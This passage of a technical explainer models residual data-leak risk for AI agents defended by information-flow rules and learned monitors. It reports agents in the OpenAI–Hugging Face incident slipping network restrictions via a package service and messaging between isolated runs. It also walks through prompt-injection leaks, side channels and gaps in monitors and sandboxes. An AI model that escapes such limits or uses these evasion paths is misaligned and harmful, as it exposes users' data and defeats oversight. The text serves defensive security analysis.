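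- Side channel: the data leaves through timing, order or the choice of action.

For each path k, let wₖ be its share of attempts, aₖ the chance that the rules pass an attempt on that path, and mₖ the chance that the monitor misses an attempt the rules have passed. The residual risk per attempt is

R = Σ wₖ aₖ mₖ.

The numbers below are invented to show how the formula works.

| Path | Share of attempts | Rules pass | Monitor misses, of those passed | Leaks per 100 attempts |
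|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled flow | 84% | 0% | – | 0 |
| Wrong label | 10% | 50% | 20% | 1.0 |
| Permitted release | 5% | 80% | 30% | 1.2 |
| Side channel | 1% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| All paths | 100% | 10% | 32% | 3.2 |

The rules stop half of the wrongly labelled attempts because the policy also checks integrity, and one false label may not satisfy both checks. The monitor does worse on releases than on wrong labels because it has to judge whether the user consented. Most of the auto mode mistakes that Anthropic examined were errors in this judgment. The monitor misses every side-channel leak because the text it reads is harmless.

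The monitor's average miss rate in this example is still 5%. It would have missed only 1.8 (2%) of the 90 attempts that the rules block, and it misses the 3.2 that get past both defences, for a total of 5 in 100. Both of the developer's original figures were therefore correct, but the true risk is 3.2%, more than six times their product.

The example also shows that a better monitor may not make the agent safer. Suppose the developer retrains the monitor until it catches every leak that the rules already block. Its average miss rate falls from 5% to 3.2%, but the residual risk doesn't change.

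### What the averages can and can't establish

If all the developer has is the two averages, some limits still hold. Both defences can't fail together more often than the more reliable one fails alone, so with a pass rate a and a miss rate m,

max(0, a + m − 1) ≤ R ≤ min(a, m).

Here that gives a range of 0 to 5%. The top of the range is the monitor's own miss rate, so the averages alone don't prove that adding labels to the monitor prevented any leaks.

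To narrow the range, the developer needs to know how strongly the failures are linked. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation for two layers that judge the same input:

R = am + ρ √(a(1 − a) m(1 − m)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of failure. The multiplication rule is the special case ρ = 0. A risk of 3.2% in the example corresponds to ρ ≈ 0.41, and the highest correlation possible with these two averages is about 0.69, which gives the 5% limit.

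Reliability engineers call the underlying problem common-cause failure. A nuclear plant may have two cooling pumps so that one can take over from the other, but a flood can disable both. The simplest model, the beta factor, assumes that a share β of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables all of them. For two identical components that each fail with probability Q, the chance that both fail is roughly

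βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

If the rules and the monitor each fail with probability Q = 5%, and their failures are independent, both fail together 0.25% of the time. If only a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, that rises to about 0.7%. More detailed models, such as the alpha-factor model, have separate parameters for how often exactly two, three or more components fail together. Nuclear engineers estimate these parameters from decades of failure records, which agent developers don't have.

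Several things could cause an agent's rules and monitor to fail together. The most direct is a monitor that relies on the same labels as the rules. FLOWSEAL, for example, checks messages only against registered records, so if nobody has registered the salary list, neither defence would stop a leak of it. In the table, the monitor's miss rate for that kind of wrong label would be 100% rather than 20%.

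Layers can also fail together without sharing any part, because some cases are hard for all of them. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) cites Eckhardt and Lee (1985), who showed that independently written programs can fail on the same inputs just because some inputs are harder than others. The path table shows a coarse version of this. Most attempts are easy for both defences to stop and a few are hard for both, but multiplying the average failure rates ignores that overlap.

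### Studies that measured joint failure

Yang ran the most relevant test so far, on 1,119 agent actions that people or models had written and labelled in advance. Of these, 560 were actions a defence should block, such as exposing a credential or deleting a database. Yang checked each action with a set of 174 text-matching rules and with four language models acting as judges.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
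|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The number of actions that both the rules and the judge missed was close to what the multiplication rule predicts, while the two judges both missed almost five times as many as it predicts. The judges' result corresponds to β ≈ 0.46 in the beta-factor model. Using a judge from a different company didn't help much. When Yang collected verdicts from a DeepSeek model with full records, its misses overlapped with the other judges' misses about as much as theirs overlapped with one another.

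Yang also converts each result into a number of equivalent independent layers,

n = ln R / ln g,

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. Two independent layers give n = 2. If an action that a judge refers to a person counts as a miss, any two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules plus one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. The invented example above comes to 1.3.

These results support combining different kinds of defence, but they don't show that information-flow control and a monitor fail independently. Yang's rules search the text of an action for patterns and don't track where data came from. Such rules fail when the wording is unfamiliar, but a judge that evaluates meaning may still work. A label check fails when a label is wrong or a release is too broad, and the monitor may lack the information to detect either error. No published study seems to have measured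 how often label checks and monitors fail together.

Even for text-matching rules, Yang couldn't establish that the rules and the judges miss actions independently. Yang found no correlation, but the data were too sparse to rule out a moderate one, and an equivalence test with limits fixed in advance failed. The test actions and the rules also came from Yang's own project. On 558 risky commands from another team, the rules missed 77% and the judges missed 60% to 73%. The overlap between their misses was about halfway between what independence would produce and the maximum possible.

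A layer's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to how much it adds to the other layers. Adding rules for cloud services had an effect like that of retraining the monitor in the example. It cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught nothing that the original rules and any three of the judges had all missed. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of the actions on its own, yet for each group of three judges it caught two or three actions that the group had missed.

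Alotaibi and Ahmed studied attempts to make a chatbot give harmful answers, not data leaks, but they attacked the safeguards both separately and together. When they attacked each of six safeguards alone, all six failed on the same 47% of requests. When they attacked all six together, 57% of requests succeeded. The best single safeguard let through 65%, so combining them helped, but by less than half as much as the separate tests had suggested.

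Combining safeguards also increased false alarms more than expected. When seven safeguards were tested separately, 60% of harmless requests were refused by at least one of them, but the combined system refused 83%. Some safeguards changed the prompt before later ones acted, and the combination caused refusals that no safeguard caused alone. The models were small and old, so the percentages won't carry over to a current agent, but an agent's monitor can interact with its other defences in the same way.

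By contrast, *CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots, calculates its combined risk from estimates. It takes each layer's bypass rate from earlier literature, assumes a correlation of 0.7, and calculates an attack success rate of about 8%, compared with over 90% for one layer. Assuming a correlation gives a more cautious result than simply multiplying the bypass rates, but the result is no more reliable than the assumed value.

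### What a test with few or no leaks proves

Suppose a developer runs n independent attempts against the complete system and finds no leak. If the true risk is p, the chance of that outcome is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

A test of 100 attempts without a leak is therefore consistent with a risk of up to 3%. To support a claim of less than one leak in 1,000 attempts, the developer needs about 3,000 attempts without a leak. The upper end of a two-sided interval is slightly higher, at about 3.7/n, which gives the 0.4% quoted earlier for 949 tasks without a successful attack.

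The risk estimate for the LLMbda agent on AgentDojo's banking tasks depends heavily on what counts as an independent attempt. Garby and colleagues paired 16 user tasks with nine attacks, giving 144 pairs, and ran each pair three times with each of three models. If all 1,296 runs count as independent, the two successful attacks mentioned earlier give a 95% interval of roughly 0.02% to 0.56% for the attack success rate.

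But in 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack was almost bound to fail because it needed a tool that a plan for the user's task would normally never call, such as a payment tool when the user had only asked for a summary of recent transactions. The other 47 pairs account for 423 runs, and two successes in those runs give an interval of about 0.06% to 1.7% for the attack success rate.

Even that interval is too narrow, because running the same attack three times isn't the same as trying three different attacks. Garby and colleagues therefore base their intervals on the number of pairs. For a model that resisted all 141 runs of the 47 pairs, the attack success rate could still be as high as 7.6%. For GPT-5.2, the model with the two attack successes, the upper limit is 10%. These limits apply only to attacks like those in the benchmark, which the researchers fixed in advance.

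None of them is a leak rate, either. The two successful attacks made the agent pay the attacker, and neither exposed any data. Most benchmarks for prompt injection count hijacked tasks, and that count differs from the risk of a leak in several ways:

- It leaves out leaks without a hijack. An agent that overshares with a colleague, or reveals a user's interests through the links it opens, has followed no planted instruction.
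- It can include runs that did no harm. In CaMeL's original evaluation, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's text matching counted the quotation as a successful attack.
- It gives every success the same weight. An attack that extracts one first name scores the same as one that copies the whole mailbox.
- It mixes the model's resistance with the defence's. If the model ignores 99% of planted instructions, even a useless defence will appear to stop 99% of attacks.

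The path formula starts from attempts that would succeed if nothing stopped them, so it needs tests that force the injection to succeed, as Zhou and colleagues did with ELBA.

The size of a leak also matters when comparing paths. In the example, wrong labels and side channels each cause one leak per 100 attempts, but the wrongly labelled file might contain 500 salaries, while the side channel might reveal two bits. A developer can instead multiply each row by the number of records or bits at stake and add up the results.

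### Risk over many attempts

If every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one leak in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Attempts | Risk if p = 0.5% | Risk if p = 3.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 27.8% |
| 50 | 22.2% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 96.1% |

This works reasonably well for honest mistakes, which no attacker is directing. Suppose a company's agents do 1,000 tasks a day, and one task in 1,000 would cause a leak without defences. With a residual risk of 3.2%, the company should expect about one leak a month.

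The formula is less reliable for attacks, because p is usually an average over many attacks that nearly always fail and a few that often work. Both successes against the LLMbda agent came from the same pair and the same model, so that attack succeeded in two of its three runs and every other attack failed in all of its runs. As an extreme case, suppose 3.2% of possible attacks always succeed and the rest never do. An attacker who picks one attack at random and repeats it 100 times still has a 3.2% chance of success, while one who tries 100 different attacks has a 96.1% chance and can keep reusing any attack that works.

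An attacker who learns can also choose the path. The shares in the first table describe a mixture of accidents and unselective attacks, but an attacker who knows about a weak path can use it every time. The risk per attempt is then the largest value of aₖmₖ:

| Path the attacker uses every time | Risk per attempt |
|---|---|
| Correctly labelled flow | 0% |
| Wrong label | 50% × 20% = 10% |
| Permitted release | 80% × 30% = 24% |
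| Side channel | 100% × 100% = 100% |

The first row shows the main contribution of fixed rules, since an attacker can't get past a correct label by rewording a request. On the other paths, the monitor's miss rates would probably rise if the attacker adapted. In tests by Alotaibi and Ahmed, a safeguard let through 3% of one attacker's attempts but 19% of those by another attacker, who used a different method and a thirtieth of the search effort. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on a model to tell instructions from data.

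A developer can limit the number of attempts by acting on failed ones. Suppose each attempt leaks with probability R, and each failed attempt leads someone to shut the attacker out with probability s. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is then

R / (R + s(1 − R)).

With R = 3.2% and s = 10%, the attacker's chance of success is about 25%. If every failure leads to a shutdown, the attacker gets only one attempt and the chance falls to 3.2%. This calculation also assumes a constant R, but it shows why a blocked call is worth investigating even though no data got out. However, shutting out one account does little if the attacker can write from another address.

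### How to make the estimate

A developer can work through the terms in this order, starting with those that determine what the later tests should contain:

1. **Define a leak and an attempt.** Decide whether partial facts and inferences count, and record how much data each leak exposes. Decide also how to score a call that the monitor refers to a person. In Yang's test, one judge's miss rate rose from 1.4% to 9.8% when such referrals counted as misses. They should count as caught only if a person really reviews them, and that person's errors then belong in the estimate too.
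2. **Test the rules on correctly labelled data.** Have the planner request forbidden calls directly, through every outbound tool. The pass rate should be zero. Any success is a bug in the software or a tool missing from the policy, so the developer should fix it before going on.
3. **Audit the labels.** Draw a random sample of data and tools and compare each label with the permissions, authorship or behaviour it should reflect. If 300 labels contain no error, the error rate could still be up to 1%. Sensitive data needs a separate sample, because a few wrong labels there matter more than many on lunch menus.
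4. **Review the releases.** Log every exception that a rule, a model or a person grants, and have someone check a sample against what the user wanted.
5. **Test the monitor on what the rules pass.** A random set of 1,000 attempts like those in the example would contain only about 50 wrong-label leaks that the rules passed, 40 releases and 10 side-channel leaks, so it is better to collect cases for each path separately. With 20 misses in 100 wrong-label cases, the monitor's miss rate on that path would be between about 13% and 29%.
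6. **Attack the complete system.** Give the testers full knowledge of the defences and let them adapt. If they leak data more often than the path estimates predict, they have probably found a missing path or an interaction between the defences.
7. **Repeat the tests after changes.** The developer should log which model answers each call, since it may not be the one requested. In Yang's study, a different version of one judge answered 50 of 112 batches, and in 36 of those only the logged model name revealed the switch.

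Some terms in the risk estimate remain a matter of judgement, however much the developer tests. Past incidents may show how often data leaks accidentally through each path, but not which path a future attacker will choose. A list of side channels covers only those that someone has thought of. Reviewers can compare a policy with examples of what users want, but they can't yet prove that it captures what users intended.

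For these terms, the developer can state a range and calculate how much it changes the total. If side channels account for 0.5% to 5% of attempts, and the share of correctly labelled flows changes to compensate, the residual risk in the example ranges from 2.7% to 7.2%. Testing the monitor on more text wouldn't narrow that range, but restricting which sites the agent can contact might.

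## What do deployed agents use, and which permissions can it justify?

A developer can restrict which sites an agent contacts without labelling data or recognising a leak. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer some version of this defence. Of the large developers, Microsoft has done the most to put label tracking into products, but users or developers have to switch it on.

| Product | Defence against leaks | On by default? | Main gap |
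|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot CLI | One label for the whole conversation | No, experimental | Covers only some GitHub tools |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Labels, hidden variables and a quarantined model | No, the developer configures it | Depends on the developer's labels |
| ChatGPT | Lockdown Mode, which cuts off live web access | No | Disables many features and doesn't cover Codex |
| Claude Code | Auto mode's learned monitor | Yes, on Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans | Misses some leaks |
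| Claude Code | Sandbox with a list of allowed sites | No | Covers only shell commands |
| Chrome's agent | Limits on sites, a learned critic and user confirmations | Yes | The planner still reads untrusted pages |

Microsoft's entries date from June 2026 and Chrome's from December 2025, so both companies may have changed their products since.

### Has anyone adopted the dual-model designs?

An August 2026 article in SC Media claims that no mainstream agent software has adopted CaMeL or the dual-LLM pattern, and names Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI among others. The article is sponsored content from a security company and recommends other measures that companies can buy or build now. Its claim is slightly too broad.

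The clearest exception is Microsoft Agent Framework, a mainstream toolkit for building agents. Microsoft says that one configuration setting makes an agent hide untrusted results in variables and query them through a quarantined model, as in FIDES. This is the dual-LLM pattern, although its availability in the toolkit doesn't show how many developers use it.

GitHub Copilot CLI, a finished coding agent, has the simpler design, with one label for the whole conversation. One label is enough to stop an attack that researchers demonstrated in 2025. In the attack, a stranger opens an issue in a public code repository, asking for information from a private one. An agent with access to both reads the private repository and posts the answer publicly. With Microsoft's setting on, the conversation is labeled both untrusted and private by the time the agent tries to post, so the software refuses the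 public post. An agent that works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, can finish without interruption.

Google's version borrows less from the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL. Parker (2025) writes in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that they partly inspired Chrome's "User Alignment Critic", a second model that receives a description of each proposed action but no web content, and vetoes actions that don't serve the user's goal. Unlike the planner in Willison's pattern, Chrome's planner reads untrusted text, and the critic then checks the actions it proposes. The critic is therefore a learned monitor that attackers can't send text to directly, and it doesn't guarantee where data goes.

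None of these companies describes a finished product that runs CaMeL or the full dual-LLM pattern by default.

### Rules about destinations

A list of allowed destinations is a fixed rule, but it isn't information-flow control. It checks where a call is going, whereas permitted flow checks who may read the data. The list therefore lets an agent send both the salary list and a cake recipe to a listed site, and neither to an unlisted one. If the company's mail server is listed, emails to the manager and to the stranger are both allowed, because both go through that server. To block the email to the stranger, the developer has to restrict recipients inside the mail tool.

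The strictest destination rule in a consumer product is probably ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a setting that limits browsing to saved copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. Planted instructions can still reach the model, but the setting blocks the usual ways of sending data out. Users give up a lot for this protection, since the setting also turns off agent mode and deep research. OpenAI launched it for organisations in February 2026, extended it to personal accounts in June, and considers it unnecessary for most users.

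OpenAI warns that leaks remain possible even in *Lockdown Mode*, through connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. In company workspaces, administrators decide which apps stay available. The setting doesn't change network access in Codex, which has its own list of allowed domains.

Chrome's design applies the idea task by task. The planner proposes websites, and a separate check that never sees web content decides which are relevant. Some sites are read-only, and others are writable, meaning the agent can also click and type on them. Data from any readable site can go only to writable ones. This is a coarse form of flow control, because it limits which sites can receive data but doesn't track individual values. If a task needs both webmail and a shop, private mail could still reach the shop. The limits that software enforces also depend on a model's judgment of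 which sites are relevant. Google first released a simpler version that tracks only the writable sites.

### How a sandbox enforces the list

In Claude Code's sandbox, for example, the operating system stops shell commands from connecting directly to the network. They can connect only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each requested hostname against lists of allowed and denied domains. The sandbox also blocks the type of traffic that most name lookups use, so the earlier `ping` leak should fail inside it.

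The list of allowed sites starts empty. When a command needs a site that isn't listed, the user decides whether to allow it. In auto mode, the learned monitor reviews the site together with the command, and its approval applies only to that command. Anthropic lets administrators refuse all unlisted sites. Without that setting, a fixed rule enforces the list, but a model can add sites to it.

The boundary also has openings that a user might not expect:

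- Claude's own web-fetching tool and any local MCP servers run outside the sandbox, and its list of domains doesn't limit them.
- By default, sandboxed commands can read almost the entire computer, including files with passwords.
- If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it outside.
- If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless someone has changed the default.
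- The proxy relies on the hostname that the command supplies. Code can sometimes name an approved site while sending encrypted traffic to another.

Anthropic therefore warns that the sandbox "is not a complete isolation boundary". A company can close the first opening by running all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine.

### When an approved destination leaks

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine with a list of allowed domains. InfoQ (2026) reports that an outside researcher got around this restriction with a malicious file, which made Claude upload the user's files to an attacker's account through Anthropic's own file-storage service. The upload passed the check because the list included Anthropic's domain, which Cowork needed to function.

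Anthropic added a proxy that accepts only the session token issued to that virtual machine, so requests with an attacker's credentials now fail. The rule now restricts which account can receive the data as well as which domain. InfoQ concludes more generally that allowing a domain gives access to every function reachable through it.

The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident had a similar cause. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the agents had permission to use a service for downloading software packages. They got past the network restrictions by making web requests through that service. They could also write to the service, which let supposedly isolated runs exchange messages.

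Agents can also leak data through their chat replies. *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports on six months of agent testing by NVIDIA's red team, whose job is to attack the company's own systems. Many agents held one employee's credentials but answered anyone on the internal network. When network rules blocked sending credentials out directly, the testers often got the agent to reveal them in its replies.

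The surest way to prevent leaks is to keep secrets away from the agent. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's point that credentials that never enter a sandbox can't leak from it, whatever the cause. Claude Code can give commands a placeholder for a password, and the proxy substitutes the real one only in requests to approved sites. This works for passwords, which the agent can use without seeing, but not for the Project X emails, which it has to read.

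NVIDIA's testers found that network restrictions made their attacks slower and less reliable, because every step had to go through the agent. They give no success rates, and NVIDIA recommends its own sandbox among others, so the report is better evidence of how agents fail than of how often they do.

### The case against relying on monitors alone

Microsoft, NVIDIA and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* all argue that security can't depend only on defences that work most of the time. Guidance from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and Amazon's cloud division says "The model is never the control" (quoted in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*).

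Bhattarai and Vu (2026) give the most formal version of this argument in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*. They argue that if a system decides what counts as an instruction from the text alone, with no reliable record of its source, an attacker can write text that has a nonzero chance of passing as a trusted instruction. They only sketch the proof. That chance could be one in two or one in a billion, so the theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't show that monitors are too weak for a particular job.

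NVIDIA's testers point out that coding agents constantly run tests and install packages, so a model that reviews commands tends to approve `pytest` and `npm install`. If an attacker controls the test file or the package, those commands run the attacker's code, even though the reviewer judged them correctly by their appearance.

Capable agents also get past fixed rules, as the Hugging Face incident showed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes that failure to an unguarded path and argues that fixed rules are easier to repair. If a developer narrows what a correctly enforced rule allows, the rule still blocks everything it blocked before. Updating a monitor doesn't guarantee this, and the updated auto mode missed a few attacks that the earlier version had caught.

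### The case for relaxing strict rules

Bhattarai and Vu accept that fixed rules will sometimes block legitimate work, but they say a system should block fewer than 5% of harmless actions, reduce task success by less than 10%, and execute no forbidden actions.

Neither family of defences clearly meets all three conditions in published tests. FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark but failed to complete far too many tasks. Auto mode raised few false alarms but missed some data thefts.

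Critics of strict rules also point out that people work around defences that get in their way. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rules to pre-approve shell commands. Many of these rules approve a whole programming language, which in effect approves any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. These users were avoiding approval prompts, not label checks, and Anthropic published the figures to promote its monitor, but a strict rule also gives no protection once users turn it off.

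*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* agrees that agents sometimes need to follow outside documentation or release selected data. It suggests that signed documentation could justify a looser label, provided a policy authorises the change. The disagreement is therefore more about who or what may grant exceptions than about whether to allow them.

### When a monitor is good enough

A third position is that models are improving fast enough for monitors to handle low-stakes work. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* cites Anthropic figures showing that, before any added safeguards, prompt injection attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5. OpenAI plans to remove its "Elevated Risk" warnings from features once its safeguards are strong enough. The SANS and Amazon guidance lets low-impact actions run unattended when confidence is high, but sends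 every high-impact action to a person.

Whether the stakes are low enough depends on what a leak would cost. Let q be the share of tasks that would leak without defences, R the residual risk per attempt and L the loss from one leak. If asking a person costs c per task and the person would catch every remaining leak, relying on the monitor is cheaper when

q × R × L < c.

With the earlier illustrative values of one attempt in 1,000 tasks, a residual risk of 3.2% and 10 cents per approval, the monitor is cheaper for leaks that cost less than about $3,100. Leaks of most meeting notes would cost less than that, but a leak of a customer database would cost more.

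If an attacker finds the permitted-release path, where the example's risk was 24%, the limit falls to about $420. If attempts also become ten times as common, the limit falls to about $42. SC Media cites a Google study that found 32% more malicious injection attempts on public web pages in February 2026 than in November 2025. It also cites tests in which human attackers got past all twelve defences they tried.

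Better resistance to injection also doesn't help when the user passes on the attack. Forkast describes a test in which a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt, and the agent sent cloud credentials to an outside address. The model treated the instruction as the user's own. An integrity label would also have marked it as trusted, since software normally trusts the user's messages. A permitted-flow check on the credentials, or a rule against unlisted destinations, would have applied regardless of who gave the instruction.

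### Which permissions to grant

Which permissions to grant depends on the task and on who can see the effects of the agent's actions. OpenAI tells administrators that reading from a trusted app carries a smaller risk of leaking data than writing to it, and advises against enabling a write action unless they can confirm that no attacker could see the result. A comment in a private file may have fixed recipients, but the same comment in a public repository counts as "open web".

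In the table, "no outbound access" means that only the user sees the result and that the display loads no outside images or links. Each cell names the defence a developer can rely on for that decision, then the evidence the developer needs.

| Kind of task | No outbound access | Fixed recipients | Open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data-independent**, such as summarising three emails | **Sandbox.** Forbidden calls fail through every tool, including link previews. | **Permitted flow, with a person approving exceptions.** An audit finds the labels correct, and outside text can't change the recipient. | **Permitted flow on every request.** The label audit also covers the user's own messages, and private data can't enter an address. |
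| **Data-dependent with a constrained answer**, such as creating an event if an email asks for one | **Sandbox.** The same tests, plus a check that the answer can't trigger harmful changes. | **Permitted flow plus a limit on answers.** Someone has approved the questions, and the software counts bits per secret across tasks. | **Permitted flow, with a person approving any visit that depends on a secret.** Tests measure what a website's owner can infer. |
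| **Open-ended**, such as doing whatever a to-do list requires | **Sandbox.** Saved files and memories keep their labels, so a later task can't release them. | **Permitted flow, with a person approving exceptions and a monitor for oversharing.** The monitor has a measured miss rate on releases that the rules allow. | **A monitor, for low-value data only.** Adaptive attacks on the full system support the estimated loss. For sensitive data, no current defence is sufficient. |

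The permissions in the first column are the easiest to justify because the sandbox can enforce them without analyzing the task. A hijacked agent can't leak the mailbox if no data can leave the sandbox, though it can still give the user a false summary.

When the recipients are fixed, a list of approved destinations isn't enough to prevent leaks, because an approved recipient may not be allowed to read everything the agent has read. The Project X summary is in this column, so the agent can send it unattended only if the manager is allowed to read all the sources.

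The bottom-right cell combines private data, untrusted content and an outbound channel. The "Agents Rule of Two", which SC Media summarises, would forbid this combination because it allows an agent at most two of three things: untrusted input, sensitive access and the ability to make external changes. A developer can often avoid the combination by dividing the work. If the user wants the Project X report to include competitors' prices, one agent without mailbox access can search the web, and a second agent without web access can combine the results with the emails. The software should label the search results as untrusted when it passes them to the second agent. The user also has to keep confidential details out of the search request, because outsiders can see the first agent's searches.
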